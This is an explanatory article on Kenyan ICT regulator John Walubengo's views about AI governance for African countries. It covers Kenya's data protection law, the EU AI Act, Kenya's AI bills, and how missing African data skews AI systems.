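# John Walubengo on AI governance for African countries and global AI rules

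## John Walubengo and the rules that shaped Kenya's debate

John Walubengo is a Kenyan specialist in information and communications technology (ICT) who has taught the subject, advised government on it, written a newspaper column about it and, most recently, worked as a regulator. His arguments about artificial intelligence (AI) concern the laws African governments should adopt and the shortage of African data in AI systems. He gained some experience of lawmaking on two taskforces that Kenya's ICT ministry set up in 2018, one on blockchain and AI and the other on data protection.

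According to a speaker's biography, Connected Kenya's *John Walubengo* (2022), he holds a mathematics degree from Kenyatta University, a master's in business IT from the University of Portsmouth, and professional certificates in systems auditing and data privacy. He directed IT courses at Strathmore University and was the founding dean of the computing faculty at Multimedia University of Kenya, where he also lectured. An earlier profile, re:publica's *John Walubengo, MSc, BSc, CISA* (2018), also lists consulting for government and a weekly column. The column ran in the Nation, one of the region's largest dailies. He also contributes essays to KICTANet, a Kenyan think tank and discussion network on ICT policy. Mutung'u and Mutemi thank him for his feedback in *Data protection in Kenya*, a KICTANet research paper.

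John Walubengo has been a Deputy Data Commissioner at the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), which enforces Kenya's data protection law, since at least July 2025, though the Nation's author page, *John Walubengo*, still calls him a lecturer. The ODPC (2025) described him then as the deputy in charge of compliance, while an undated conference page, Afrobitcoin's *Walubengo John*, puts him in charge of research, policy and quality assurance, so his portfolio may have changed. The ODPC (2026) still called him a Deputy Data Commissioner in March 2026. That September, Capital FM's *MCK boss among 13 shortlisted for Data Commissioner role* (2026) listed a "Nyonges John Walubengo", very probably the same man, among the candidates for the top post. In November, President William Ruto instead nominated Lydia Chelagat, previously head of legal services at the Communications Authority,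 and allAfrica (2026) reported that her name had gone to the National Assembly for vetting.

In July 2025, Walubengo gave a talk on "smart regulations" for data, AI and digital platforms at a government technology summit in Nairobi. According to the ODPC, he spoke on the Data Commissioner's behalf. He said that data protection law does not aim to stifle innovation, and that the office would open a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms can develop new products while staying within the law. This is the office's policy, and he may well agree with it, but his columns and essays are a better guide to his own views.

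### The blockchain and AI taskforce

The ICT minister established the Distributed Ledgers Technology and Artificial Intelligence Taskforce on 28 February 2018, according to Digital Policy Alert's record of the gazette notice. Bitange Ndemo, a former permanent secretary in the ministry, chaired it. Korir (2019), writing for the ministry, lists Walubengo as a member and says the taskforce handed over its report on 25 July 2019. The report had 123 pages and 12 recommendations, according to Business Daily's *Charting the way forward in Kenya's Blockchain adoption*.

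Most of them were about blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly alter. The taskforce saw corruption as Kenya's great obstacle and tamper-proof records of land titles, medicines, farm subsidies and eventually votes as a remedy. AI was a secondary topic. The writer and researcher Nanjala Nyabola examined the report in detail for a commission at Oxford University and found it noticeably less specific about AI than about blockchain (Nyabola, 2021, *Old Cracks, New Tech*).

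The taskforce wanted permissive regulation that would encourage firms to invent and adopt. Its main tool was again a sandbox. According to Nyabola, the state would suspend existing laws that might prohibit some AI activities, so that innovators could work without fear of breaking them, which goes further than the sandbox the ODPC later announced. Business Daily mentions a sandbox only for financial technology. The taskforce also asked the government to bring the Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 into operation, roll out a national digital identity system, and set up an expert group to monitor AI developments abroad and prepare the country for them.

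South Africa Today reported that the taskforce called for regulation of both technologies. A later Nation report on plans for an AI law recalls the taskforce's view that regulators must support innovation and competition while protecting consumers, financial stability and human life. Few people would disagree with that, but it gives little help to a legislator who has to decide whether a bank may let software refuse a loan.

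The taskforce was more concrete about what could go wrong. Among the risks it identified, Nyabola lists mass unemployment, particularly in the civil service, wider state surveillance, biased systems, and the use of AI in weapons and cyberattacks. The taskforce also observed that local training data was scarce, so many AI systems had learned from data on countries unlike Kenya and could fail dangerously when used in Kenya. But Nyabola found that its plans for deploying AI did not consider privacy, even though they relied on the government collecting large amounts of data about citizens. This is odd, given that the ministry had a second taskforce working on data protection and Walubengo belonged to both.

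These findings belong to a team of 14, but they overlap in places with what Walubengo wrote under his own name. In *Why Kenya should care about blockchain and artificial intelligence*, a column the Nation published in the taskforce's first weeks, he warned that AI decisions are only as good as the dataset behind them. His example was software that reads chest X-rays for rural clinics without a radiologist, where faulty data could kill. He proposed storing critical datasets on a blockchain, which would protect them from tampering but would not fix a collection of X-rays from the wrong population.

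When the report came out, he welcomed it in another column, *Kenya blockchain report a welcome move*, in the Nation. He explained AI briefly, gave most of the space to blockchain and did not discuss how to regulate AI. But he made one remark relevant to his later subject when he defended the taskforce's caution on cryptocurrencies against bitcoin enthusiasts. He wrote that Kenya must "make deliberate choice on what we need, given our developmental circumstances".

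### The Data Protection Act and its European model

The data protection taskforce had a narrower job and a clearer effect. The ministry appointed it through a gazette notice of 11 May 2018 to draft a policy and a bill to implement the right to privacy in Article 31 of the constitution. Its drafts were out that year, and Kenya's Ministry of ICT (2018) invited comments on them by 19 September 2018, though accounts of Walubengo's career sometimes say that both taskforces reported in 2019.

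Walubengo described the work in *Data protection Act*, a column in the Nation advising other African countries. He wrote that a data protection bill had made little progress in over ten years in parliament, and that the minister's 12-member team was meant to restart it. Law students researched the strengths and weaknesses of data protection laws in and outside Africa. Foreign experts then helped the members settle disputed clauses, and the public commented, mostly online because money for meetings was short. He wrote that the drafting took about nine months, but the ministry's dates allow for only about four, unless the members began before their formal appointment. Nearly all his advice is about procedure, such as appointing people with legal, technical and policy skills, paying for a competent secretariat and keeping good records. The method he recommends begins with reading foreign laws,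 but he does not tell other countries which one to copy.

The taskforce drafted the *Privacy and Data Protection Policy 2018* (Kenya's Ministry of ICT, 2018), which gave people rights to see, correct and erase data about themselves. It obliged organisations to assess risks to privacy and report breaches, and it proposed an independent regulator. The Senate's ICT committee had produced a competing bill (Techweez, 2018). Privacy International, a London-based campaign group, welcomed the ministry's effort but found "a number of significant shortcomings" in the taskforce's bill.

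A lawsuit finally moved parliament to act. In 2019 the government began collecting biometric data for a national identity system, the Huduma Namba, and threatened to deny services to people who did not register. Members of minority groups sued, fearing that the new system would carry over the discrimination of the old one. Nyabola writes that the litigation forced the government to suspend the scheme and hastily pass a privacy law. Deloitte's *Kenya Data Protection Act* likewise attributes the speed to concern over the Huduma Namba, and dates the president's assent to 8 November 2019. Much of the credit for the Act's passage therefore belongs to the people who sued, though the taskforce also deserves credit for a worked-out draft and a round of public consultation.

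Its model was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect the same month the taskforce began. The GDPR sets conditions for handling personal data, gives individuals enforceable rights, and binds many firms outside Europe that handle the data of people inside it. The seven headings under "principles" in the taskforce's draft, from lawfulness and purpose limitation to accountability, are the seven principles of the GDPR's Article 5. The Act kept most of this. World Privacy Forum's *Expert Commentary* finds the similarities in section 25 of the Act "very clear". Both laws require organisations to collect data for a stated purpose, take no more than they need, keep it accurate and delete it in time. Section 25 also includes the principle that data may leave Kenya only with proof of safeguards or with consent, while the GDPR covers transfers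 abroad in a separate chapter.

One of the rules Kenya borrowed from the GDPR already applies to AI. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. The taskforce's draft included a right to object to such decisions, and the wording of section 35 of the Kenyan Act is close to that of Article 22.

*A Comparative Perspective On Privacy Safeguards in Kenya and Uganda*, from CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, cites cross-border business and the need to align with international practice as reasons for copying the GDPR. There is also a commercial incentive, because the GDPR lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection the European Commission judges adequate, and a similar law helps a country make that case. Kenya may have copied EU law before. In January 2018 Dinga, a member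 of KICTANet's mailing list, wrote in *Data Protection Bill* (2018) that he understood Kenya's 2009 bill to be a verbatim copy of the EU's 1995 directive, the GDPR's predecessor, though this is only one person's understanding. The accounting firm PwC, in *Implications of the GDPR on Kenyan entities* (2018), assumed that the coming law would follow the GDPR.

People who suggest that Kenya also borrow European AI law have this precedent in mind. Marianne Kitany, a member of parliament, told the Nation that her proposed AI law drew on the EU's AI Act, Indian rules and the laws of American states. As of mid-2026 Kenya still had no dedicated AI law in force, according to *AI laws and regulation in Kenya*, a guide by the law firm CMS, although an Artificial Intelligence Bill had appeared that year. The precedent is real but limited, because the AI Act requires different skills from both firms and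 the regulator. The GDPR governs keeping records about people, which every school and shop does. The AI Act works more like the safety law for lifts or medical devices, with technical files, testing and product marks.

### How the EU AI Act works

The EU AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU has since changed parts of its timetable. *What the new EU AI Act means for Kenya*, an article by a Kenyan advocate in Mwanaspoti, sets out the Act's four levels of risk. The Act bans practices it considers an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour and then treats them badly in an unrelated part of life. High-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, are legal but subject to heavy duties. Limited-risk systems are subject to transparency duties. For example, users of a customer-service chatbot must be told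 that it is a machine. Minimal-risk systems, such as spam filters, are left almost unregulated. A separate set of rules covers the large general-purpose models behind today's chatbots.

If a company in Nairobi sells a retailer in Rotterdam a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs, the EU AI Act treats the program as high-risk. The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. It exempts some tools that do only minor preparatory work, but not tools that profile individuals, and ranking people on their work history is profiling.

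Before the sale, the Nairobi company must:

- run a continuing process for finding and reducing risks to applicants' health, safety and rights;
- check its training and test data for bias, and make sure the data suits the place where the client will use the tool;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give the client clear instructions and design the tool so that a person can oversee it and overrule it;
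- reach a suitable level of accuracy and security.

It then assesses its own compliance, signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the product, enters it in an EU database and appoints a representative inside the EU. After the sale it must keep monitoring the tool and report serious incidents. The retailer must also put a competent person in charge of oversight, keep the logs for at least six months and tell applicants that the system is being used to help decide about them. Breaches of these duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a small company the limit is the lower of the two.

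The company's Nairobi address does not exempt it, because the Act covers any provider that places a system on the EU market, wherever it has its office. The Act also covers providers abroad when people use the system's output inside the EU, so the company would still be covered if it kept the software in Kenya and emailed a ranked list to Rotterdam. Mwanaspoti's contributor concedes that smaller Kenyan firms may find the rules daunting, and suggests that they could concentrate on limited-risk products or treat compliance as a mark of quality. The first suggestion does not help a firm that only does recruitment. The second depends on whether European clients bring in enough money to pay for the paperwork.

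If the same company sells the same program to a supermarket in Nakuru, the AI Act does not apply. Kenya's Data Protection Act gives applicants a right concerning fully automated decisions, but no law requires the company to produce a technical file or register the tool as high-risk. The rules differ most on data. European law would require the company to show that a tool built on Kenyan CVs suits Dutch applicants, but no matching AI rule would require a Dutch company selling in Nakuru to show that its tool, built on Dutch CVs, suits Kenyans.

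Walubengo's arguments bear on both halves of that example. One question is whether African states should follow Europe's rules, another power's, or their own, for which the African Union has had a non-binding continental strategy since 2024. The other is how, and on whose terms, African data should enter AI systems.

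## Foreign AI laws, African rules and a voice in global talks

Walubengo (2023) compared the great powers' approaches to AI in *KICTANet Initiates Dialogue on AI Policy and Regulation in Kenya*, a short essay published on 21 November 2023. The essay was about a round table on AI policy that KICTANet had called for 16 November, which Kakusu (2023) announced in *Roundtable on Policy Discussion on AI in Kenya*.

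### The round-table essay

Walubengo describes the US, the European Union and China as racing to shape the world's AI policy. He thinks the US treats AI as a matter of safety and security and the EU treats it as a matter of human rights and data protection, but he finds the philosophy behind the Chinese industry unclear. Strict rules slow developers down, so those in unregulated markets tend to have an advantage. But leaving the industry unregulated encourages irresponsible AI, and he notes that some people consider the dangers existential.

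Walubengo favours a middle course for Kenya, self-regulation, which he calls the "sweet spot". Companies and civil society groups would draft a code of conduct, which regulators would then endorse and oversee. He cites the media, advertising and credit card industries as precedents. He concedes that self-regulation may not cover everything, and turns to the "AI Pyramid", a framework from Jovan Kurbalija, who directs the Diplo Foundation, a think tank. The pyramid has four layers: hardware, data, models and applications.

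At the hardware layer, Walubengo expects Kenya to keep buying computing power from richer countries, at prices that hold its developers back. The data layer raises questions about bias, ownership and the entry-level labelling work that companies send to developing countries. The model layer raises the question of liability. If a self-driving car has a fatal accident, responsibility could fall on the carmaker, the software developer, the 5G provider whose network delivered the stop signal late, or the passenger who failed to take over. At the top layer, applications, "Wanjiku", Kenyan shorthand for the ordinary citizen, types in sensitive information without knowing what an application's owners will do with it. Walubengo leaves these questions open and asks for more discussion.

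The essay does not recommend that Kenya follow the United States, the European Union or China. Its pyramid is more useful than its sweet spot because it separates problems that a code of conduct could address, such as banks refusing loans without human review, from those it could not, such as the cost of computing in Nairobi.

The precedents are also weaker than they look. Card networks can enforce their security standard because a shop that ignores it may lose the ability to take cards. The companies behind the most widely used AI models are mostly American or Chinese, and nothing obliges them to follow a code drafted in Nairobi. A code for the Kenyan banks, hospitals and employers that use those models could still work, and is probably the best version of his proposal.

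### How the three powers have changed

The essay's description of the US became outdated fastest. Three weeks before the essay, President Biden had signed an order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. According to Vellum's *The AI Scramble*, Washington now prioritizes American dominance in AI and wants to reduce regulatory friction.

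The EU was still negotiating its AI Act when Walubengo wrote, and the final Act draws as much on product safety law as on human rights. Business Daily's *How EU law will impact AI regulation in Africa*, a column not known to be his, gave 2 August 2026 as the Act's effective date. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards companies needed were late. The new dates would be December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI.

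Opponents of copying Europe can fairly cite this delay. A bloc with 27 national governments and a dedicated AI Office could not get ready on time, so a country with one small regulator should expect to need longer. But the Commission's proposal kept the bans and the risk tiers, so the delay is little evidence that the Commission considers the Act a mistake.

China's approach to AI regulation was less mysterious than Walubengo suggested. By November 2023 it had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and public generative AI services, though no single AI law. It has since required labels on AI-generated content, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and appealed to developing countries.

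### Walubengo's case for a light touch

Walubengo takes a firmer line in *AI Regulation*, an undated KICTANet essay that was online by April 2025. He calls the EU's approach "heavy-touch" and fears that it would discourage investors and developers. He observes that home-grown African AI is hard to find, so the first task, he says, is to nurture an industry. For emerging markets, he prefers regulatory sandboxes, industry standards and self-regulation with some official oversight.

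His best argument is that a country may pass an AI law and soon find that it lacks the people and tools to enforce it. *State of AI Policy in Africa 2025* (Shehu and Onunwa, 2025) gives this some support, reporting that 35 African countries have data protection laws but few have regulators with the technical capacity to audit algorithms. This also counts against his own remedy, because an agency that cannot audit an algorithm cannot tell whether a company is keeping to its code either. Weak capacity is little reason to prefer codes to laws, but it is a reason to have fewer and simpler rules, such as a duty to tell job applicants that software has ranked them.

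He also warns that overregulation could drive development offshore and favour technology giants that can afford to comply. The advantage to large companies is a serious worry, but the loss of development is less of a concern in a country that, by his own account, has little local AI.

After saying that different legal systems make harmonisation difficult, Walubengo writes that a "one-size-fits-all global regulatory framework may be needed". He adds that Africa's shortages of data, computing power and skills strengthen the point. This is puzzling in an essay that argues against rigid rules, and he may have meant the opposite. It would therefore be unwise to cite the passage as evidence that he advocates a global AI treaty.

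### Copy, wait, enforce or pool

The case for adapting the EU Act is better than its critics allow. Kenyan companies with European clients must meet the Act's standards anyway, as Mwanaspoti's contributor points out. If Kenya had a similar law, the Nairobi company with the CV-ranking program could prepare one set of documents for both Rotterdam and Nakuru. Kenya would also get categories that others spent years working out, as it did with the GDPR.

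In *AI regulation in Africa*, Yilma and Mutung'u reply that African countries should ground their rules in African realities and move past European parameters. Much depends on how many Kenyan AI companies sell to Europe. If most sell only at home, they would pay for European paperwork without gaining European customers.

Others would build first and legislate later. When Kaberi (2024) asked KICTANet's mailing list *Should we regulate AI in Africa?*, Tevin Mwenda Gitonga answered with the example of M-Pesa, Kenya's mobile money service. As he understands the history, the industry decided to build and see where it went, and Kenya became a power in digital finance. If the country must regulate, he would begin with a strategy and changes to existing laws. Walubengo took no part in the thread, but his view is close to Gitonga's. The Habari Network reports that Bitange Ndemo, who chaired the taskforce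 on which Walubengo sat, has also warned African governments not to over-regulate AI.

M-Pesa is a good precedent for delaying legislation, but not for leaving an industry unsupervised. The central bank let the service start in 2007, four years before parliament passed a payments law, but it monitored the service and required customers' money to be held in trust accounts. It also had to supervise only one licensed company, based in Nairobi, whereas an AI regulator would face hundreds of products, many from companies with no local office.

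Adam Lane, in the same thread, asked which gaps in the law need filling. If someone makes a fake video that causes a riot, existing law may be enough to punish them. Lane sensibly thought that some cases would need new laws and others would not, which suggests considering the harms one at a time. The Data Protection Act gives the rejected job applicant in Nakuru some help, but it does not require anyone to test the program for bias before the supermarket uses it. A petition to the High Court contained a broader complaint that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatens privacy and equality. The court issued an order on the petition on 6 February 2026, according to iAfrica.

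The last option is for countries to make rules together. The Observer (2026), a Ugandan newspaper, argues that Kenya's rules will affect Ugandan businesses and workers whatever Uganda does, because the two countries share a common market in the East African Community. A joint rule would matter more to a foreign company than a rule made by Kenya alone, and several countries could share the few people able to audit an algorithm. But joint rules can be slow to take effect. The convention on cybersecurity and data protection that the African Union adopted in 2014 took nine years to get the 15 ratifications it needed to enter into force. The East African Community may be better placed to make joint rules, since it has its own legislative assembly.

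### Kenya's two bills

Kenya has tried to legislate twice. The Robotics Society of Kenya asked parliament to enact the first bill in a petition that the Speaker announced on 29 November 2023, according to the legal news service DataGuidance. *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (2023), which made no headway, would have set up a society to oversee the field. The industry strongly opposed it. WeeTracker's *Kenya's Attempt To Control AI Has Not Gone Down Well* (2024) describes a delegation from the American Chamber of Commerce urging parliament to reject the bill, and Lawrence Muchilwa complained in the KICTANet thread that bills of this kind serve to keep others out and enrich a few people. NACOSTI's *Why AI and Robotics Sector Needs Smart Regulations Urgently* (2024), a post on the state science commission's site, objected that the bill mirrored frameworks from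 the Global North.

The episode is awkward for Walubengo's sweet spot because a group from within the industry proposed rules for the industry, and the group's peers suspected it of gatekeeping.

In March 2025 the government launched a national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030. It needs at least 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion), half of it for digital infrastructure, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*. The ICT minister, William Kabogo, promised an AI bill within four months. But the bill that reached the Senate in February 2026 came from Karen Nyamu, a nominated senator. At the time, the ministry and KICTANet were leading their own consultations, as Orembo (2026) notes in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*.

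Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill takes its basic structure from the EU AI Act. Its memorandum names the Act among the standards it aims to match, according to Amnesty Kenya's *AI Bill- Child Online Protection Memorandum*. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026) lists the same four tiers of risk as the EU Act. Providers and users of high-risk systems would have to assess risks and effects on human rights before deployment, keep documentation, make decisions explainable and allow a qualified person to override the system. A new AI Commissioner would classify systems, audit them and keep a public register of the high-risk ones.

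Other parts of the Bill are more specific to Kenya. It gives county governments a role and favours sandbox projects that address national needs. Where AI affects employment, providers would have to assess the likely job losses and help retrain workers, a duty with no real counterpart in the EU Act. Amnesty Kenya found that the Bill also leaves out several of the Act's provisions on children.

In places the Bill is more burdensome than its EU model. The EU lists specific high-risk uses, none of them in farming, whereas the Bill describes high-risk systems as those used in critical sectors, including healthcare, finance and agriculture. In The Standard's *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, George Nyongesa argued that a startup helping farmers predict crop yields should not be treated the same as a multinational deploying facial recognition. Under the Bill's wording both could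 be high-risk, unless the Commissioner or later regulations narrowed the category.

For the more serious offences, which include failing to assess the effect on jobs, the Bill sets a maximum penalty of a five million shilling fine (a little under $40,000), two years in prison, or both. Guilty directors could also be liable. The fine would be trivial for a global technology company, but the prison term would be a serious threat to the founder of a small Nairobi company. Walubengo does not seem to have written about the Bill, but his worry that heavy rules favour very large companies applies well to this clause.

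Onyango (2026), one of the Bill's defenders, compared it with nine global standards in *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* and found strong alignment. That alignment is useful to companies that operate in several countries, but it shows only that the Bill's text resembles the standards, and a regulator still has to enforce it.

*The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027* (Latif, 2026) raises a different objection, that the Bill deals with harm to individuals but overlooks AI's effects on Kenya as a whole. Walubengo's pyramid helps explain this. Risk tiers apply mainly to the top layers, where a system makes a decision about somebody. Kenya's dependence on foreign computing power lies at the bottom, and classifying applications by risk does not reduce it.

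The Bill is now unlikely to pass. Ngugi (2026) reported in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* that a Senate committee rejected it in October over fears that its penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation. On 4 December, Whitehead (2026) reported in *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* that the committee had recommended that the Senate not proceed and that legislation wait for a national policy. The ministry began work on that policy in November 2025, according to CIPIT's *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*. For now Kenya has no heavy AI law, which is roughly what Walubengo wanted, but it also lacks the code of conduct and oversight he wanted instead.

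### The African Union's strategy

Neither of Walubengo's essays mentions the African Union, which has had its own plan since July 2024. Its *Continental AI Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, building capabilities, minimising risks, stimulating investment and fostering cooperation. It recommends that states write national strategies, apply and amend their existing laws, and look for gaps before adding new ones. Its position on regulation is therefore closer to Adam Lane's than to Karen Nyamu's.

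The strategy is not legally binding, and a government that ignores it faces no penalty. It is a policy document that the member states' ministers endorsed, whereas the AU usually creates legal duties through treaties, which each state chooses whether to ratify.

Yilma and Mutung'u count more than a dozen African countries with AI strategies, out of the AU's 55 members, and say that many of these strategies follow the EU's approach. The AU's continental plan, however, was meant to adapt AI to Africa's context. Shehu and Onunwa found in October 2025 that most strategies lacked indicators or reporting systems to track progress, and that governments rarely turned their ethical language into binding rules. Without such indicators, it is hard to tell how much of the continental plan countries have put into practice.

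### Seats at the United Nations

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One is a scientific panel of 40 experts, which assesses evidence but does not make policy. Its members serve as individuals, so formally no African state has a seat on it, and neither does the US or China. No more than two members may share a nationality. The other is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every member state, first held in Geneva in July 2026. It does not write binding rules. CIPESA's *What Global South Civil Society Wants from AI Governance*, a joint statement by campaign groups, used the occasion to question who shapes AI systems and whose interests they serve.

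A shortage of experts probably limits African states at the UN more than a lack of formal access does. Any government can send a delegate to the Dialogue, but the delegate needs technical staff at home to prepare a position on, say, how to test a model. National regulators need the same scarce people to audit algorithms. This is an inference from what is known about regulators, since nobody seems to have measured the expertise of African negotiating teams.

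In other forums, the problem is access. The law firm White & Case lists the UN, the G7 and the OECD among the bodies that have issued AI frameworks, but the G7 and the OECD have no African members. Kenya is better placed than most of its neighbours. It attended the first AI Safety Summit in Britain in 2023 and, a year later, was the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes.

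Even with more experts and more invitations to global talks, African governments would have little bargaining power. Africa has about 2% of the world's data centres, according to the Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa*, so its governments have little computing capacity to offer or withhold.

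## African data: why it is missing and who should control it

In *Africa Left Behind*, a short essay that KICTANet published on 30 April 2024, Walubengo (2024) writes that most AI systems work badly for Africans because developers train them on data from North America, Europe and Asia. Software trained to recognise skin diseases from pictures of white patients will misdiagnose black patients. Voice assistants struggle with African accents, and Google Maps confuses drivers by reading out African road names in an English or French accent. A teaching program may mark down a pupil for answering in a local dialect, and a credit-scoring tool may misjudge a borrower who uses M-PESA instead of a credit card.

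He names no foreign product except Google Maps, and he cites no studies. But research supports his skin example. In 2022, Daneshjou and colleagues found that skin-diagnosis algorithms did worse on dark skin when tested on pictures of patients from Stanford's clinics. Further training on a more varied set of pictures closed the gap. This is good evidence that missing data was the problem, although patients in California would have had few of the tropical infections that a clinic in Kisumu sees.

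Walubengo wants African companies and research institutes to collect and publish local datasets, and foreign developers to work with local partners. He also wants governments to write laws that make it easier to share data while protecting privacy. He mentions an objection about cost, but the KICTANet text is garbled. It reads that integrating African data "could be more convenient and cost-effective", but the rest of the sentence, about legal and logistical hurdles, shows that he means the opposite. In several other places, "needs to" seems to have replaced "fails to". An editing tool may have caused these errors, and the same problem could explain the odd sentence in his essay on AI regulation that seems to call for a global framework.

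### A trader without a credit card

In the credit example, the applicant might be a woman who sells vegetables in Nakuru. Her customers pay her by M-PESA, she pays her supplier the same way, and she has never owned a bank card. She applies to a lender whose scoring software comes from an American company. The company built it from records of past American borrowers, which showed how many cards each person had, how close they were to their limit, how often they paid late, and whether they repaid the loan. The software calculated which of the other facts tended to go with repayment.

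When the lender enters the trader's details, almost all of these fields are blank. The software still has to produce a number, and one common method is to score her like other people with blank records. In the US, those are often young people, recent immigrants and people whom banks have turned down. Suppose 20% of them failed to repay, so the software puts her risk at 20%. A lender that rejects anyone above 10% will then reject her, even if only 5% of Nakuru traders with steady M-PESA takings like hers fail to repay.

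The rejection also hides the mistake, because without giving her a loan, the lender never collects the repayment record that would have corrected her score. The software can also err in the other direction, by rating a clerk with a clean credit card record and three unpaid mobile loans as safe. A model that uses only card data misses a great deal of commerce. Mobile money transactions reached $1.4 trillion in 2023, according to GSMA (2024), the trade body for mobile operators.

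M-PESA records would fix much of this if the lender also has records of who repaid. Transactions alone show that the trader is busy, not that she is likely to repay. The records would do little for a trader whose customers pay in cash, or who runs her stall from her brother's phone. If earlier lenders unfairly turned women away, a model trained on their decisions could produce the same bias. Even with a more accurate score, the interest rate could still be unfair.

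Kenyan lenders understood the value of phone data long before Walubengo wrote. Since 2012 M-Shwari, a savings and loan service run by the mobile operator Safaricom and a Kenyan bank, has used customers' mobile records to decide how much to lend them. In this case the data exists in Kenya, but few companies can access it.

### How well models handle African languages

Researchers have tested Walubengo's claim most thoroughly on language. For IrokoBench, a benchmark whose final version appeared in 2025, Adelani and colleagues had people translate three kinds of test into 17 African languages: judging whether one sentence follows from another, solving school maths problems, and answering multiple-choice questions. The 16 models they ran scored much lower in African languages than in English or French. The best open model, which a Nairobi startup could download and run itself, scored only 63%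 as high as the best proprietary model, GPT-4o.

The gap has since narrowed, at least for the bigger languages. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results on a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects and was professionally translated into 14 languages. GPT-5 answered about 90% of the questions correctly in French, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba. Companies have released several stronger models since then, so Walubengo's claim is probably now too sweeping for typed Swahili.

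These results are less reassuring than they look. The exam was written for Americans, and a model could pass it in Swahili without knowing how a Kenyan savings group works. The exam covers Swahili and Yoruba, which have tens of millions of speakers each, but leaves out most of Kenya's dozens of smaller languages. Because it is typed, it also does not test whether a model understands a Kenyan accent, which was Walubengo's complaint.

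Walubengo calls the absence of African data an oversight by developers, but much of the cause predates AI. NTU (2025), a university in Singapore, points to decades of policy that favoured colonial languages in schools, media and government. As a result, people wrote and recorded less in African languages, and basic tools such as spell-checkers and suitable keyboards are often missing. Developers could not simply download a large body of text in Luo, for example.

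Someone therefore has to create the data. The African Next Voices project has recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, according to Techsoma Africa, a trade site. That averages 500 hours per language. Researchers asked native speakers to describe pictures and respond to prompts, and the project is releasing the recordings openly.

*Africa-relevant open datasets* (2025), from the German development agency GIZ, is the broadest survey of existing data. Its compilers screened more than 500 datasets and chose 180, including 56 on agriculture, 28 on healthcare and 27 on language. Only seven consist of audio, and only seven come specifically from Kenya, although another 104 cover Africa as a whole. The survey describes African data as mostly open and recently updated, but the compilers favored open and recent datasets, so this is weak evidence about African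 data in general. It also repeats a claim that just 2% of the world's AI training data comes from Africa. The reference given for that figure has an identifier ending in 1234567, which looks like a placeholder, so it would be unwise to rely on the figure.

### Data that exists but stays locked up

Walubengo had already written about inaccessible data in *Data Divide*, an essay of 14 June 2023. He observes that online taxi companies know which routes people travel most, and that public minibus operators could use this knowledge to plan new services. But the taxi companies have little reason to help potential competitors. He therefore suggests starting with mobile operators, which can use phone signals to see how people travel and have no stake in transport. They could anonymize the data and publish it.

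This is a sensible idea, but anonymising the data is harder than he implies. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of phone location records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving a rough place and time, were enough to single out 95% of them. Removing names would therefore not protect a Nairobi commuter whose home and office are known. The company holding the records could more safely publish totals, such as how many people travelled from Rongai to Westlands between seven and eight in the morning, and leave out routes that only a few people use. These totals would give minibus operators nearly all the information they need.

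The essay also mentions data trusts and cooperatives, in which a third party manages shared data under agreed rules, but does not choose between them. GSMA's *Strengthening Kenya's Data Ecosystem for AI* (2026) found that Kenyan data was still fragmented, uneven in quality and often inaccessible.

Privacy law can also hinder sharing. The ODPC's *AI Guidance Note* (2026) applies the Data Protection Act's limits on collecting and reusing personal data to AI systems, so a hospital that X-rayed patients to treat them cannot simply pass the images to a company that wants to train software.

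CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, asked people working on AI whether such rules hold them back. *The Impact of Data Processing on The Development of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the 158 respondents generally believed the rules would hinder innovation in some way. The full report, *Impact of Data Processing on AI Innovation* (2022), covers what respondents knew about each rule, how it affected their own and other developers' ability to train models, and what would happen if the law stayed the same.

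The study's cases were Kenya, Ghana and South Africa, but 151 of the respondents worked in Kenya and only seven in all other African countries combined, so it mainly reflects Kenyan opinion. Developers know their own projects well, and their complaints deserve attention, but they have an interest in looser rules and were partly guessing about the effect on other developers. The survey did not compare the number of AI products before and after the law, or compare Kenya with a similar country without one. It also could not measure how many patients would refuse to share their records if the law were weaker. The findings are a reason to look for rules that cause needless trouble, but they are weak evidence that privacy law has slowed Kenyan AI.

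### Left out or taken

In his 2024 essay, Walubengo objects that developers leave African data out. The charge of digital colonialism is that foreign companies take that data without real consent and give little back. Both can be true, since Facebook may have records of what millions of Kenyans click on while a developer still lacks enough transcribed Luo to build a voice assistant.

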